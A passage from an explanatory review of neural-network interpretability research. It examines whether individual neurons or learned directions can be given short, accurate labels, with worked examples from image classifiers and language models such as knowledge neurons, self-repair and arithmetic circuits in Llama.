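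With the control, accuracy on ResNet50 fell from 78.8% to 76.2% for neurons and rose from 83.5% to 85.1% for learned directions, so the gap nearly doubled, from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points. This suggests that category clues had made the neurons seem somewhat easier to interpret than they are. But chance probably accounts for part of the widening, because the experiments had different participants and there is no obvious reason why a harder test should raise the score for learned directions. The researchers also inspected the new trials by hand and concluded that the control had only partly solved the problem.

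They also report that the advantage of learned directions grows in deeper layers. Accuracy with these directions rose with depth, with correlations of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after a correction for multiple tests. But with only about 80 units per network, 0.24 and 0.38 are too close to show that the effect of depth differs between neurons and learned directions in VGG16. The evidence for a difference is somewhat stronger in ResNet50.

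### Why the more interpretable network depends on the basis

With learned directions, ResNet50 was significantly more interpretable than VGG16, at 85.1% against 81.5%. With neurons, the two networks scored about the same, with ResNet50 at 76.2% and VGG16 at 77.1%. Someone who tested only neurons would conclude that the networks are about equally easy to understand.

Colin and colleagues explain this by how widely each network spreads its features over neurons. For a direction $d$ in a layer of $p$ neurons, they compute

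$$H(d) = \frac{\sqrt{p} - \|d\|_1 / \|d\|_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1}$$

where $\|d\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights and $\|d\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The score is 1 if the direction uses a single neuron and 0 if it uses all neurons equally. In a layer of four neurons, (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) scores about 0.59 and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0.

The average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16, which suggests that testing neurons one at a time would miss more of the patterns in ResNet50 than in VGG16. Learning new directions recovers the missed patterns and helps ResNet50 more.

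This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a small difference between two networks that also differ in many other ways. Colin and colleagues treat low alignment as a sign of superposition, but features that are merely rotated away from the neuron axes could equally cause it.

The score is also a poor guide to how many neurons an explanation would need. In a layer of 512 neurons, a direction spread equally over 195 of them scores 0.40, and each of those neurons accounts for about 0.5% of its squared length. A direction with one weight of about 31.6 and 511 weights of 1 also scores 0.40, but a single neuron accounts for about 66% of its squared length. A short list of neurons would therefore explain the second direction fairly well but be almost useless for the first.

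Colin and colleagues say that their result contradicts the 2024 automated study, which scored VGG16 at 89.27% and ResNet50 at 87.40%. The two studies disagree less than this suggests, because the 2024 study tested neurons, and Colin and colleagues' own neuron scores also put VGG16 slightly ahead, though the difference was not significant. The ranking changes only when learned directions are used instead of neurons.

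### Clearer units without a measure of completeness

A direction could be easy to recognise because it has little effect on the network's decisions. To rule this out, Colin and colleagues compared the attribution score of every learned direction with that of its matching neuron. They found no significant difference in ResNet50, but in VGG16 the learned directions were slightly more important.

This makes the comparison of clarity fairer, but the study measures one unit at a time. It doesn't measure how much of a layer's activity, or of the network's behaviour, a set of ten or twenty learned directions would explain. It therefore provides evidence only for the part of the comparative claim about interpretability.

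How the directions were chosen makes this limitation more serious. A neuron's top images might show sails 60% of the time, bicycles 25% and clocks 15%, while the matching direction might respond only to sails. People would find the direction clearer than the neuron, but it would cover less. Explaining everything the neuron responds to would take two more directions, for a total of three clear labels instead of one muddled one. If those directions also helped to explain other neurons, the total number of labels could still be smaller, but checking this requires a count over the whole layer.

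The 80 directions in each network can't provide that count because they don't form a basis for any layer. Each comes from a separate dictionary fitted to the top images of one neuron, and the ResNet50 sample is spread over 43 layers. Colin and colleagues recommend learning directions from full layers as a next step.

Even then, the result would depend on a careful choice of completeness measure. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (Kumar, 2026) examines methods that extract concepts from a model's intermediate activity without labelled examples. Evaluations of these methods often use a complex additional model to get from the concepts to the output. An explanation can then look clear and score highly on faithfulness even though the concepts shown to users don't clearly lead to the model's answer.

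## Labels that describe only part of what a neuron does

An explanation that picks out the right neurons can still mislead people if it labels them inaccurately. The argument for the impossibility claim assumes that short labels will often be inaccurate. Researchers have tested this assumption by measuring how well labels predict what neurons do and how much the predictions improve as the labels get longer.

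### Why the strongest activations mislead

Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 photographs through a network and records one neuron's activation. The neuron's output weight is 1, so its activation equals its effect on the output.

| Photographs | Number | Activation on each | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouses | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Cows | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| Everything else | 790 | 0 | 0 |

The top 1% of the photographs all show lighthouses, so the researcher labels the neuron "lighthouses". The label would get a perfect score if people checked it against only the strongest activations. But lighthouses account for only 100/700, or 14%, of the neuron's total effect, and anyone who relied on the label would wrongly predict that the neuron doesn't respond to any of the cows.

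In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng set each channel of ResNet50 to zero, one at a time, and ran the network on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. For each image, they averaged the resulting changes in accuracy and in loss (a measure of how little probability the network gives the right answer), each as a share of the network's total. They then sorted the images by the channel's activation and added up the sizes of the effects, starting with the images that activated the channel most.

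| Most strongly activating images | Share of a neuron's effect, average over all layers | The same in the last block of layers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 10% | 14% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 31% | 39% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 77% | 85% |

The top 15 images each have nearly nine times the average effect, but because there are so few of them, together they account for only about 0.25% of the total effect. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* bases each label on 15 images.

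These figures may exaggerate how much weak activations matter. The calculation ignores whether an effect is helpful or harmful, so small effects in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out. If ablating a neuron changes the result by 5 on one image and by 0.1 in either direction on 99 others, those 99 make up about two-thirds of the total, even though their net effect is close to zero.

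A label based on the strongest activations could still be accurate if weaker activations had the same cause. To test whether they did, Oikarinen and Weng divided the activations of some neurons into eight equal ranges and counted the kinds of image in each. One neuron responded to birds in every range, though to different birds at different strengths. Another responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Labelling methods that used only the images with the strongest activations missed the dogs.

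### Longer labels are more accurate

The obvious remedy is a more detailed label. Mu and Andreas labelled neurons in the last convolutional layer of an image classifier with logical formulas of varying length. The average agreement between formula and neuron activity (intersection over union) rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, and increased little after that. For the "bullring" neuron, agreement was 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. In their model that compares sentences, agreement was still rising at 30 concepts.

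A formula with ten concepts can still be easy to understand. Eight of the ten in the "bullring" formula are sports venues, which a person can summarize as "sports fields". When Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand, they judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated ones. A short phrase may therefore summarize the long formulas of many neurons, but it can't summarize a list of unrelated concepts.

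These formulas describe only the top 0.5% of activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) used a clustering algorithm to divide each neuron's activations into five ranges and gave each range its own three-concept formula. The average agreement was 0.15, compared with 0.08 for a single three-concept formula covering the top activations.

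Most of this gain comes from the weakest activations, where agreement averaged 0.27, compared with 0.09 in the strongest range. Formulas for the weakest range often resembled "black OR blue OR grey", which fits part of almost any photograph. Untrained networks got the same kind of formula, so a good fit here is not evidence of what the neuron has learned. These default labels made up 93% of the labels for the weakest range in the network studied most closely.

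Using the five ranges, La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85% of neurons responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range, such as windmills, closets and amusement parks. They note that these judgements are subjective, but the figure is much higher than Mu and Andreas's 31%, which suggests that many neurons look more coherent at the top of their range than they are overall.

Fifteen concepts spread over five formulas are also a lot to read for a single neuron. Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a neuron with one weighted sum:

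$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\,P(c_i \mid x)$$

Here $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is present in image $x$, $w_i$ is the concept's weight, and $s(x)$ is the predicted activation. For the invented neuron, the label "10 × lighthouse + 3 × cow" predicts every activation exactly.

A label's score is its correlation with the neuron's activation, the measure OpenAI used, and the square of the score is the share of the neuron's variation that the label explains. On the 1,000 photographs above, "lighthouses" scores 0.61, "cows" scores 0.76 and the weighted sum scores 1. "Cows" is the best one-word label by this measure, even though none of the top ten photographs contains a cow.

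Oikarinen and Weng found the weights for real neurons using SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text matches an image. They added up to ten concepts one at a time, stopping early if the next would raise the correlation by 0.02 or less. Raising that threshold gives shorter and less accurate labels. They then used a different SigLIP model to predict the activations on new images, so that they weren't testing the labels with the same model used to create them.

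*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) later scored the logical formulas in the same way. The table combines its results with those of Oikarinen and Weng for the last block of ResNet50.

| Kind of label | Concepts per neuron | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One concept, top activations | 1 | 0.12 |
| Logical formula, top activations | 3 | 0.14 |
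| Separate labels for five ranges | 5 | 0.10 |
| Separate labels for five ranges | 15 | 0.15 |
| Weighted sum | 1 | 0.24 |
| Weighted sum | 4 | 0.35 |
| Weighted sum | 5 | 0.38 |

The comparison unfairly favours the weighted sums, because the formulas draw on a list of concepts that lacks many of the animal species this network was trained to recognise. But within each kind of label, longer labels are more accurate, so there is a trade-off between completeness and interpretability even for a single neuron. Five weighted concepts still explain only about 14% of a typical neuron's variation, and an explanation with 20 neurons labelled this way would contain 100 weighted concepts.

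Oikarinen and Weng also replaced one neuron's activations with those predicted from its label and measured how much the network's loss changed. A label scores 1 if the loss stays the same on every image, and 0 if its predictions do no better than the neuron's average activation. Their weighted sums averaged 0.07, compared with 0.02 for the best earlier method. A person who knew the label could therefore reproduce very little of the neuron's effect on the network.

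A neuron can score poorly even if a good label for it exists, because the method may have failed to find that label or the model making the predictions may have misapplied it. When Oikarinen and Weng used an older model to make the predictions, with the same neurons and labels, the average correlation of their weighted sums fell from 0.38 to 0.30. They still believe much of the problem is that neurons have no simple explanation. Paulo and Belrose point out the same difficulty with SAE features, where a label's score depends on how it was written and tested as well as on the feature.

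### The same neuron can get different labels

A label also depends on which images the researchers use. If they ran the invented neuron on photographs of farms, they would label it "cows". If they used 1,000 photographs with ten lighthouses and only ten cows, the label "lighthouses" would score 0.96 instead of 0.61. The neuron is the same in every case, but a label accurate on one collection may be a poor guide to the network's behaviour on another.

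A neuron's label also depends on which concepts are available to describe it. Mu and Andreas found a neuron that detects vertical rails but was labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" because vertical rails were not on their list of concepts. Of the 128 neurons they inspected, 28 had a recognisable visual pattern that the words in the label did not make obvious. La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that their specific labels depend on the annotated dataset, although general findings, such as the default labels for weak activations, held on other datasets.

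A longer list of concepts does not always produce better labels. Oikarinen and Weng's labels had an average correlation of 0.38 with a list of 8,438 concepts, 0.34 with the 1,000 ImageNet class names, and 0.36 with the 20,000 most common English words. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that the 20,000-word list contained more noise and lacked some precise terms.

### Labels for neurons in language models

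In 2023, OpenAI tested how well GPT-4's labels for GPT-2's neurons predicted the neurons' activations, and the vast majority scored poorly. Scores rose when GPT-4 was prompted to generate counterexamples and revise its labels, and when a more capable model wrote the labels. Changing the activation function of the model being explained also raised scores, so the low scores were partly due to the neurons themselves. GPT-4's labels were still worse than those written by people.

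A high score can also be misleading. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a unit that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" is too broad, but its correlation with the unit's activation can still be high. Suppose a test has 1,000 tokens, ten of which are "stop", and the unit's activation is always 0 or 1. The correlation is 0.89 if eight of the ten follow "don't" or "won't", but 0.45 if only two do. A test that uses mainly passages that activate the unit would resemble the first case and make the label look much better than it is.

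OpenAI's hardest test used only randomly chosen passages and replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones. According to Oikarinen and Weng, most labels scored very close to 0 on this test. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same labels more strictly, by checking whether a neuron activates on all texts that refer to the labelled concept and on no others. Even the labels to which the GPT-4 method assigned the highest confidence had high error rates.

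Results for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, may not apply to later models. Scores seem to fall as models grow, and Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, describe the fall as steep. Labelling methods, however, have become much better and cheaper. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model to write labels and used it to label every neuron in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On automated measures, its labels were about as good as a human expert's.

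This removes one possible reason for poor labels, that the model writing them is too weak. But an expert's label may be inaccurate, and a model that only matches the expert will fail on the same neurons.

Explaining a model using only neurons with accurate labels can also make the model seem cruder than it is. In Mu and Andreas's sentence model, the better a neuron's label fitted, the less accurate the model tended to be when that neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60). Many of the well-labelled neurons implemented crude rules, such as treating the word "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction. In the image classifier, however, the model tended to be more accurate when neurons with better-fitting labels were active (a correlation of 0.31).

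### Asking people about the whole range

Until recently, studies in which people rated labels almost always showed them only the images that activated a neuron most, mainly because using more images was expensive. To measure how well a label correlates with a neuron's activations across ImageNet's validation set, people would have to check all 50,000 images for the labelled concept, which would cost about $600 for one label on one neuron.

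Human error is also a serious problem when concepts are rare. Raters recruited online got about 23% of judgements wrong. At that rate, if a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images, a single rater would correctly mark about 39 of those and wrongly mark about 11,500 others, so nearly all the marks would be mistakes.

In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) reduced the cost to $2.16 per label. They used SigLIP to find the images likely to affect the correlation most, showed each of 180 such images to three raters, and corrected for the uneven sampling. They then combined the ratings with SigLIP's estimates to reduce the effect of mistakes. They evaluated labels from five methods on 100 neurons in ResNet50 and 100 in a vision transformer.

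The best method, a weighted sum restricted to one concept, gives each neuron a single label chosen to fit all its activations. Its average correlation was only about 0.2, so it explained around 4% of a typical neuron's variation. Two recent methods that use large language models to write labels did no better than simpler ones, partly because they focus on the images that activate a neuron most and their descriptions are too specific.

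This is the strongest evidence so far that one-concept labels are inaccurate, because it doesn't rely entirely on a model's judgement of whether a label fits. But the exact figure is uncertain. With human ratings alone, the best averages were 0.13 for ResNet50 and 0.10 for the transformer, and raters' mistakes may have lowered the scores. The study also covers only one late layer in each network and does not test longer labels on people.

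Neurons also vary widely around the average. In the MLP layers of vision transformers, Oikarinen and Weng found some neurons whose labels had correlations above 0.9 in an automated test, and others that hardly ever activated or had no clear meaning.

### What activates a neuron and what the neuron does

Except for those that put predicted activations back into the network, the tests above concern input labels, which describe what activates a neuron. Even a perfect input label doesn't describe how the neuron changes the network's answer, which requires an output label. In OpenAI's example, the label "activates on full stops" leaves out the neuron's effect on the answer.

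In a language model, one can estimate a neuron's direct effect from its weights. When the neuron has activation $a$, it adds $a$ times a fixed vector $w$ to the current token's vector. If $u_t$ is the vector the model uses to calculate the logit of token $t$, the neuron changes that logit by approximately

$$a\,(w \cdot u_t)$$

Suppose the full-stop neuron has an activation of 2, and its vector has dot products of 1.5 with "The", 1.2 with "He" and −0.5 with "and". It then raises the logit of "The" by 3 and that of "He" by 2.4, and lowers that of "and" by 1. A suitable output label would be "start a new sentence". Another neuron with the same input label might raise the logit of a closing quotation mark instead.

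The calculation covers only the direct path to the output. A neuron in an early layer may work mainly by changing what later layers do, so the tokens it promotes directly may have little to do with its role. To test the label of such a neuron, one has to change its activation and see what effect this has. If the label is "Paris", for instance, one could run the model on a sentence about Rome, give the neuron the activation it has on a sentence about Paris, and check whether the model continues as if the sentence were about Paris.

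*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* includes a similar intervention test, which treats a label as a claim that the concept affects the output through that neuron. GPT-4's labels for GPT-2's neurons did badly on this test too, and even the neurons with the most confident labels had little causal effect. The labels may still be right about what activates the neurons. If a model spreads "Paris" over 20 neurons, changing one of them may have no visible effect, even if that neuron activates only on Paris.

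The distinction matters for explanations that connect several neurons. In Arora and colleagues' explanation of how a model gets from Dallas to Austin, the label "Texas" describes what one group of neurons represents, while "say a capital" describes what another group makes the model do. To follow the steps, a reader needs to know both for each group, which makes the labels longer. Output labels also need their own tests, because predicting activations can't show whether these labels are right. Oikarinen and colleagues leave designing rigorous tests to future work.

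## Small sets of neurons that leave computation out

A neuron with an accurate label and a clear effect on the output may still be responsible for only part of a behaviour. Researchers have several times attributed a network's behaviour to one neuron or a handful, and later work has found much of the computation elsewhere. These cases test the impossibility claim more directly than studies of labels do, because each starts from a specific small set of neurons and we can check what that set leaves out.

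### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a language model on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model was an LSTM, a network that reads text in order and carries a list of numbers, called its cell state, from each step to the next. It learned to predict the next character, without labels showing which reviews were positive.

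The researchers then used the 4,096 numbers in the final cell state as inputs to a simple sentiment classifier, and noticed that one of them, the value of a single unit, tracked sentiment by itself. A threshold on this value classified IMDB film reviews correctly 92.30% of the time, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096. They inferred that this unit holds almost all of the model's information about sentiment. When they fixed its value while the model wrote new reviews, the reviews were mostly praise if the value was positive and mostly complaints if it was negative.

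An entry in an LSTM's cell state is not a neuron in the sense used here, but an LSTM also processes each entry separately. Radford and colleagues suggest that this may encourage features to line up with single entries.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained new classifiers with and without the sentiment neuron.

| Inputs to the classifier | Accuracy on short film reviews | Accuracy on full-length IMDB reviews |
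|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76% | 92.28% |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 91.46% |
| All units except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 91.77% |

A classifier does almost as well with the sentiment neuron alone as with all the units, and it loses little when that neuron is removed. Similarly, in the max(a, b) example, either neuron is enough on its own. Radford and colleagues inferred that the other 4,095 units carry little information about sentiment because adding them improved the classifier only slightly. This doesn't follow, since adding a second source with the same information as the first improves nothing.

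Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most of these sets beat the sentiment neuron. The neuron is still easier to interpret, because a classifier with 100 inputs has 100 fitted weights, which nobody could interpret as an explanation. If it takes about 100 ordinary units to match the sentiment neuron, that neuron is a very short summary.

But it summarizes what the cell state contains, and a classifier trained on the cell state is not the language model. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the classifier's inputs and never ran the language model without it. The only evidence about the model itself is the generated reviews, which show that the unit influences the model's output but not how much of the influence on sentiment passes through it. The sample of reviews is also small, with no count of successes, and one review generated at the negative setting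 begins by calling the product a "great little item".

The label "sentiment" is also too broad. Radford and colleagues describe the unit as tracking the sentiment of the text the model has just processed. Consistent with this, Donnelly and Roegiest found that adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every short review reduced the accuracy of the classifier that used all units from 91.76% to 52.17%. One added word had little effect on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten reduced accuracy to about 50%. Averaging the cell state over the whole review nearly removed the problem.

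### Neurons that respond to one class

For an image classifier, a tempting way to find the neurons that matter is to look for those that respond to only one class of image. A common measure of class selectivity is

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average over all the other classes. The measure is 1 for a neuron that responds to one class only and 0 for a neuron that responds equally to all of them.

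In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Morcos and Leavitt review the evidence that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance. In 2018, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues ablated single units and found that highly selective ones mattered no more to a network's accuracy than unselective ones, and perhaps less. Networks with more selective units also did no better on new images.

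A highly selective neuron can matter less to overall accuracy than a less selective one because it may affect only one class. Suppose a network sorts images into 1,000 equally common classes. Neuron X has an average activation of 10 on lighthouses and 0 on everything else, so its selectivity is 1. Neuron Y has an average activation of 6 on each of 500 animal classes and 0 on the rest, so its selectivity is only 0.33. If removing X makes the network misclassify every lighthouse, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. If removing Y lowers accuracy by 2 points on each animal class, overall accuracy falls by 1 point.

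The result also depends on what one measures. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of how removing it affects overall accuracy, but found that it predicts the effect on particular classes well. Neuron X therefore matters when explaining why a network recognised a lighthouse. Removing several units at once also changes the result. Morcos and Leavitt cite one such experiment in which selectivity was mildly beneficial, and another in which removing units selective for linguistic features harmed language models more than removing less selective ones.

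Ablation can't show whether a network had to develop selective neurons, because the rest of the network learned to work with them. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training objective in 2020 to penalise class selectivity. The resulting networks performed about as well as ordinary ones, and sometimes better. Networks can therefore work without class-selective neurons, but an ordinary network may still rely on the ones it has. The result also has little bearing on neurons with labels such as "snow", which respond to a feature that many classes share and so have low class selectivity.

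### Knowledge neurons

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) made the bolder claim that a few neurons in a language model's MLP blocks express an individual fact, such as that the capital of Canada is Ottawa. In BERT, a model that fills in blanks in sentences, the search identified an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Suppressing them reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and amplifying them increased it by 31%.

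The search gave each neuron an attribution score. If $a$ is the neuron's activation on a prompt, and $P(z)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has the value $z$ and nothing else is changed directly, the score is

$$a\int_0^1 P'(\gamma a)\,d\gamma = P(a) - P(0)$$

The integral adds up the small changes in probability as the activation rises from 0 to $a$. Apart from numerical error, the score is therefore the probability lost by setting that neuron alone to zero. This makes the suppression result less impressive, because the search selects neurons whose suppression lowers the probability.

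The small number of neurons is also partly a product of the method. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, followed the same approach. They began with neurons that scored at least 20% of the maximum on at least 70% of the prompts for a fact. This gave average counts from about 0.2 to 10.5 across six kinds of fact. They then raised or lowered the 70% threshold until they had between two and five neurons. Because the search was set to end with that many, it can't show that a fact depends on so few.

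Two facts of the same kind, such as two countries' capitals, share 1.23 neurons on average, while facts of different kinds share almost none. Some of the neurons found for Canada's capital may therefore relate to capitals in general rather than to that fact alone.

Niu and colleagues applied the search to grammar, where correct answers are easier to define. BERT had to choose between words such as "this" and "these" before a noun. The search found one neuron for singular words and another for plural ones, and it found the plural neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those". Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely, including some, such as "several", that the search had not used.

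Zeroing the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between the grammatical and ungrammatical word, even though one neuron looked like an excellent candidate for the label "plural". That label was also slightly wrong, because zeroing the neuron made "scattered" less likely too. "Scattered" usually precedes a plural noun but can precede a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, and that the rest of the model determines the final choice.

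Results for facts were also weak. Niu and colleagues cite tests on two other language models in which editing the selected neurons produced the intended new answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time. This is a harder test than suppression because the model has to give a particular new answer, not just lose the old one. But even a large change in probability can leave the answer unchanged. A 29% reduction takes a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43, which may still be higher than that of any other word.

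A method called ROME succeeds far more often because it rewrites the weights of an MLP block instead of a few activations, but the change is still narrow. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", the model still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After an edit that made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

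Niu and colleagues take this as evidence that MLP blocks store patterns of words rather than knowledge. But a model may store the two directions of a fact separately, each in a small set of neurons. Even then, the label "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" would be too broad for either set and would lead to wrong predictions.

### When later layers compensate for an ablation

A neuron can do a lot even if ablating it has only a small effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, a later layer often compensated. Researchers call this the Hydra effect or self-repair.

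Suppose part A of a network adds 4 to the logit of the right answer and a later part B adds 1, for a total of 5. If A is ablated, B adds 3.5 instead, so the total falls by only 1.5 even though A normally adds 4. The backup heads in Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 circuit work in much the same way.

Compensation can also happen without a backup. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers tend to lower the score of whichever token is currently most likely. If A adds 4 and such a layer subtracts half of that, A's net contribution is 2. Ablating A also removes the subtraction, so the total falls by only 2, which understates A's direct contribution of 4.

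If A has a backup, an explanation that names only A leaves out a second route to the answer. If there is only one route and a layer weakens it, the explanation leaves out that layer. To distinguish the two cases, one can compare A's direct contribution with the loss under ablation, then check which later parts changed.

Self-repair is a particular problem for searches that remove neurons one at a time, including the search for knowledge neurons. If either of two neurons can compensate for the other's removal, both score near zero, so the search can miss the whole mechanism and select a minor neuron that has no backup. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair even in models trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for this redundancy.

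### How language models add

Arithmetic is a good test for neuron-based explanations because we know exactly what the model should compute. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) found that language models add with the help of many neurons that each apply a simple partial rule. A neuron might activate when one of the numbers falls within a certain range and raise the logits of answers consistent with that range. Together, these rules account for most of the models' accuracy.

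Neurons that each follow a partial rule can together produce an exact answer. For 47 + 38, one neuron might make answers from 80 to 89 more likely, and another might do the same for answers that end in 5. Only 85 satisfies both rules. Each neuron could have a short, accurate label, but an explanation that names only the first would leave ten possible answers. The full explanation is hard to follow because it contains many rules, even if each one is easy to understand.

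In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller set. They studied Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary sums and on questions such as which month comes six months after August. For the August question, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the model's activity from a month question into an addition problem, the model answered with the sum from the month question over 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never answered with a month.

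Much of the adding happens in the MLP block of layer 18. Unlike the neurons described earlier, each neuron in this block multiplies two weighted sums, one of which has first passed through a nonlinearity, so its activation can be negative. The researchers learned a small set of directions that carry the sum, and kept the neurons whose output vectors have more than 40% of their length within those directions. This left 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the block.

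The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A group with period 10 responds to the sum's last digit, so it treats 12, 22 and 32 alike. Each group works like a clock hand that goes round once per period, and the angle of the hand represents the sum.

| Period | Angle for 22 | Angle for 23 | Angle for 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 0° |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 144° |
| 10 | 72° | 108° | 72° |
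| 20 | 36° | 54° | 216° |
| 50 | 158° | 166° | 230° |
| 100 | 79° | 83° | 115° |

The short periods clearly separate neighbouring numbers such as 22 and 23, which the long periods barely separate, but the long periods are needed to separate 22 from 32. When the researchers zeroed only the two neurons with period 2, the model gave more probability to the numbers next to the right answer, which have the opposite parity.

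They also tested the whole set by zeroing either the 28 neurons or all the others in the same block.

| Task | Full model | Only the 28 neurons kept in the block | The 28 neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers up to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 days ahead | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% |
| Months, up to 12 months ahead | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% |
| Hours, up to 24 hours ahead | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% |

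Zeroing the 28 neurons destroys about 75% of the model's above-chance ability at addition, while zeroing the rest of the block destroys about 9%. This is much stronger evidence than we have for knowledge neurons, because it shows both that the model loses most of this ability without the set and that it keeps most of it when only the set remains in the block.

The set is incomplete. When only the 28 neurons are kept, most of the additional errors involve two large numbers, and Feucht and colleagues suspect that the cut-off they chose by eye excluded some neurons with long periods. When the 28 are zeroed instead, the model still adds correctly 24.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing, so something else contributes. Both tests also left every other layer intact, so the 28 neurons don't explain how the two numbers reach the right position in the text or how 14 becomes February.

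### Whether 28 labels explain addition

Some of the 28 neurons have fairly simple labels. One of the two neurons with period 2 is active when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other is active when two even numbers make an even sum. Neurons in the larger groups are harder to label because they determine the angle together.

In a simplified version of the group with period 5, neuron A moves the tip of the clock hand right or left, and neuron B moves it up or down. If we measure angles anticlockwise from the right, a sum of 22 corresponds to 144°, so A's activation is −0.81 and B's is 0.59. If we remove B, the hand points straight left, at 180°. This is halfway between the angles for 22 and 23, so the group's output fits sums that end in 2 or 7 and sums that end in 3 or 8 equally well.

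"Left or right" is a true and very short label for A, but it is useless to a reader who doesn't know about the clock. In the harbour example, a reader could guess how "masts" and "water" combine. Here, how the neurons' outputs combine is most of the explanation, so a reader would learn more from six group labels and the rule for adding the outputs than from 28 separate labels.

Every neuron-based explanation arguably needs a rule for combining neurons, even if the rule is only to add up their contributions. If we allow such a rule, 28 precise labels explain most of this one step. The labels would have to specify how strongly each neuron responds to each pair of numbers and in which direction it moves the hand, so they would be more like small formulas than words. Whether this counts as a set of individually labelled neurons depends partly on the definition. Other units might reveal the same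 structure, since Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many transcoder features closely match single neurons.

Feucht and colleagues tested the clock account by changing the angles in layer 18 to those of a different sum. On average, the model's answers moved to the new sum, as the account predicts. But the researchers had to multiply the change by ten, and the method largely failed on some questions, such as the one about three months after January. The clocks are part of how the model gets its answer, but later layers seem to use other information too.

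### Curve detectors written by hand

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested a neuron-based explanation more strictly. They studied a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that each respond to curves facing a particular way. Neurons in earlier layers detect short lines at various angles. A curve detector adds these neurons' responses to lines that follow its curve and subtracts their responses to lines that run against it.

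In a simplified version, a detector for arches takes input from three positions. It adds 1 for each of these: a rising line on the left, a flat line in the middle and a falling line on the right. It subtracts 1 each for a falling line on the left and a rising line on the right. Its bias is −1.

| Shape | Left | Middle | Right | Weighted sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | Rising, +1 | Flat, +1 | Falling, +1 | 2 | 2 |
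| Straight line | Flat, 0 | Flat, +1 | Flat, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Valley | Falling, −1 | Flat, +1 | Rising, −1 | −2 | 0 |

Rotating the same pattern of weights gives detectors for curves facing other directions, so one short rule can explain the large number of weights in the whole family of detectors.

The researchers then wrote the weights of such a circuit by hand from their explanation, without any training. The artificial neurons responded to curves much as the learned ones do. With the artificial neurons in place of the learned detectors, InceptionV1 regained part of the accuracy it loses without any curve detectors.

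Unlike ablation, writing the weights by hand also tests the labels, because the weights are based only on the explanation. If a line detector were mislabelled, or if the explanation left out the subtraction, the artificial curve detectors would respond to the wrong shapes.

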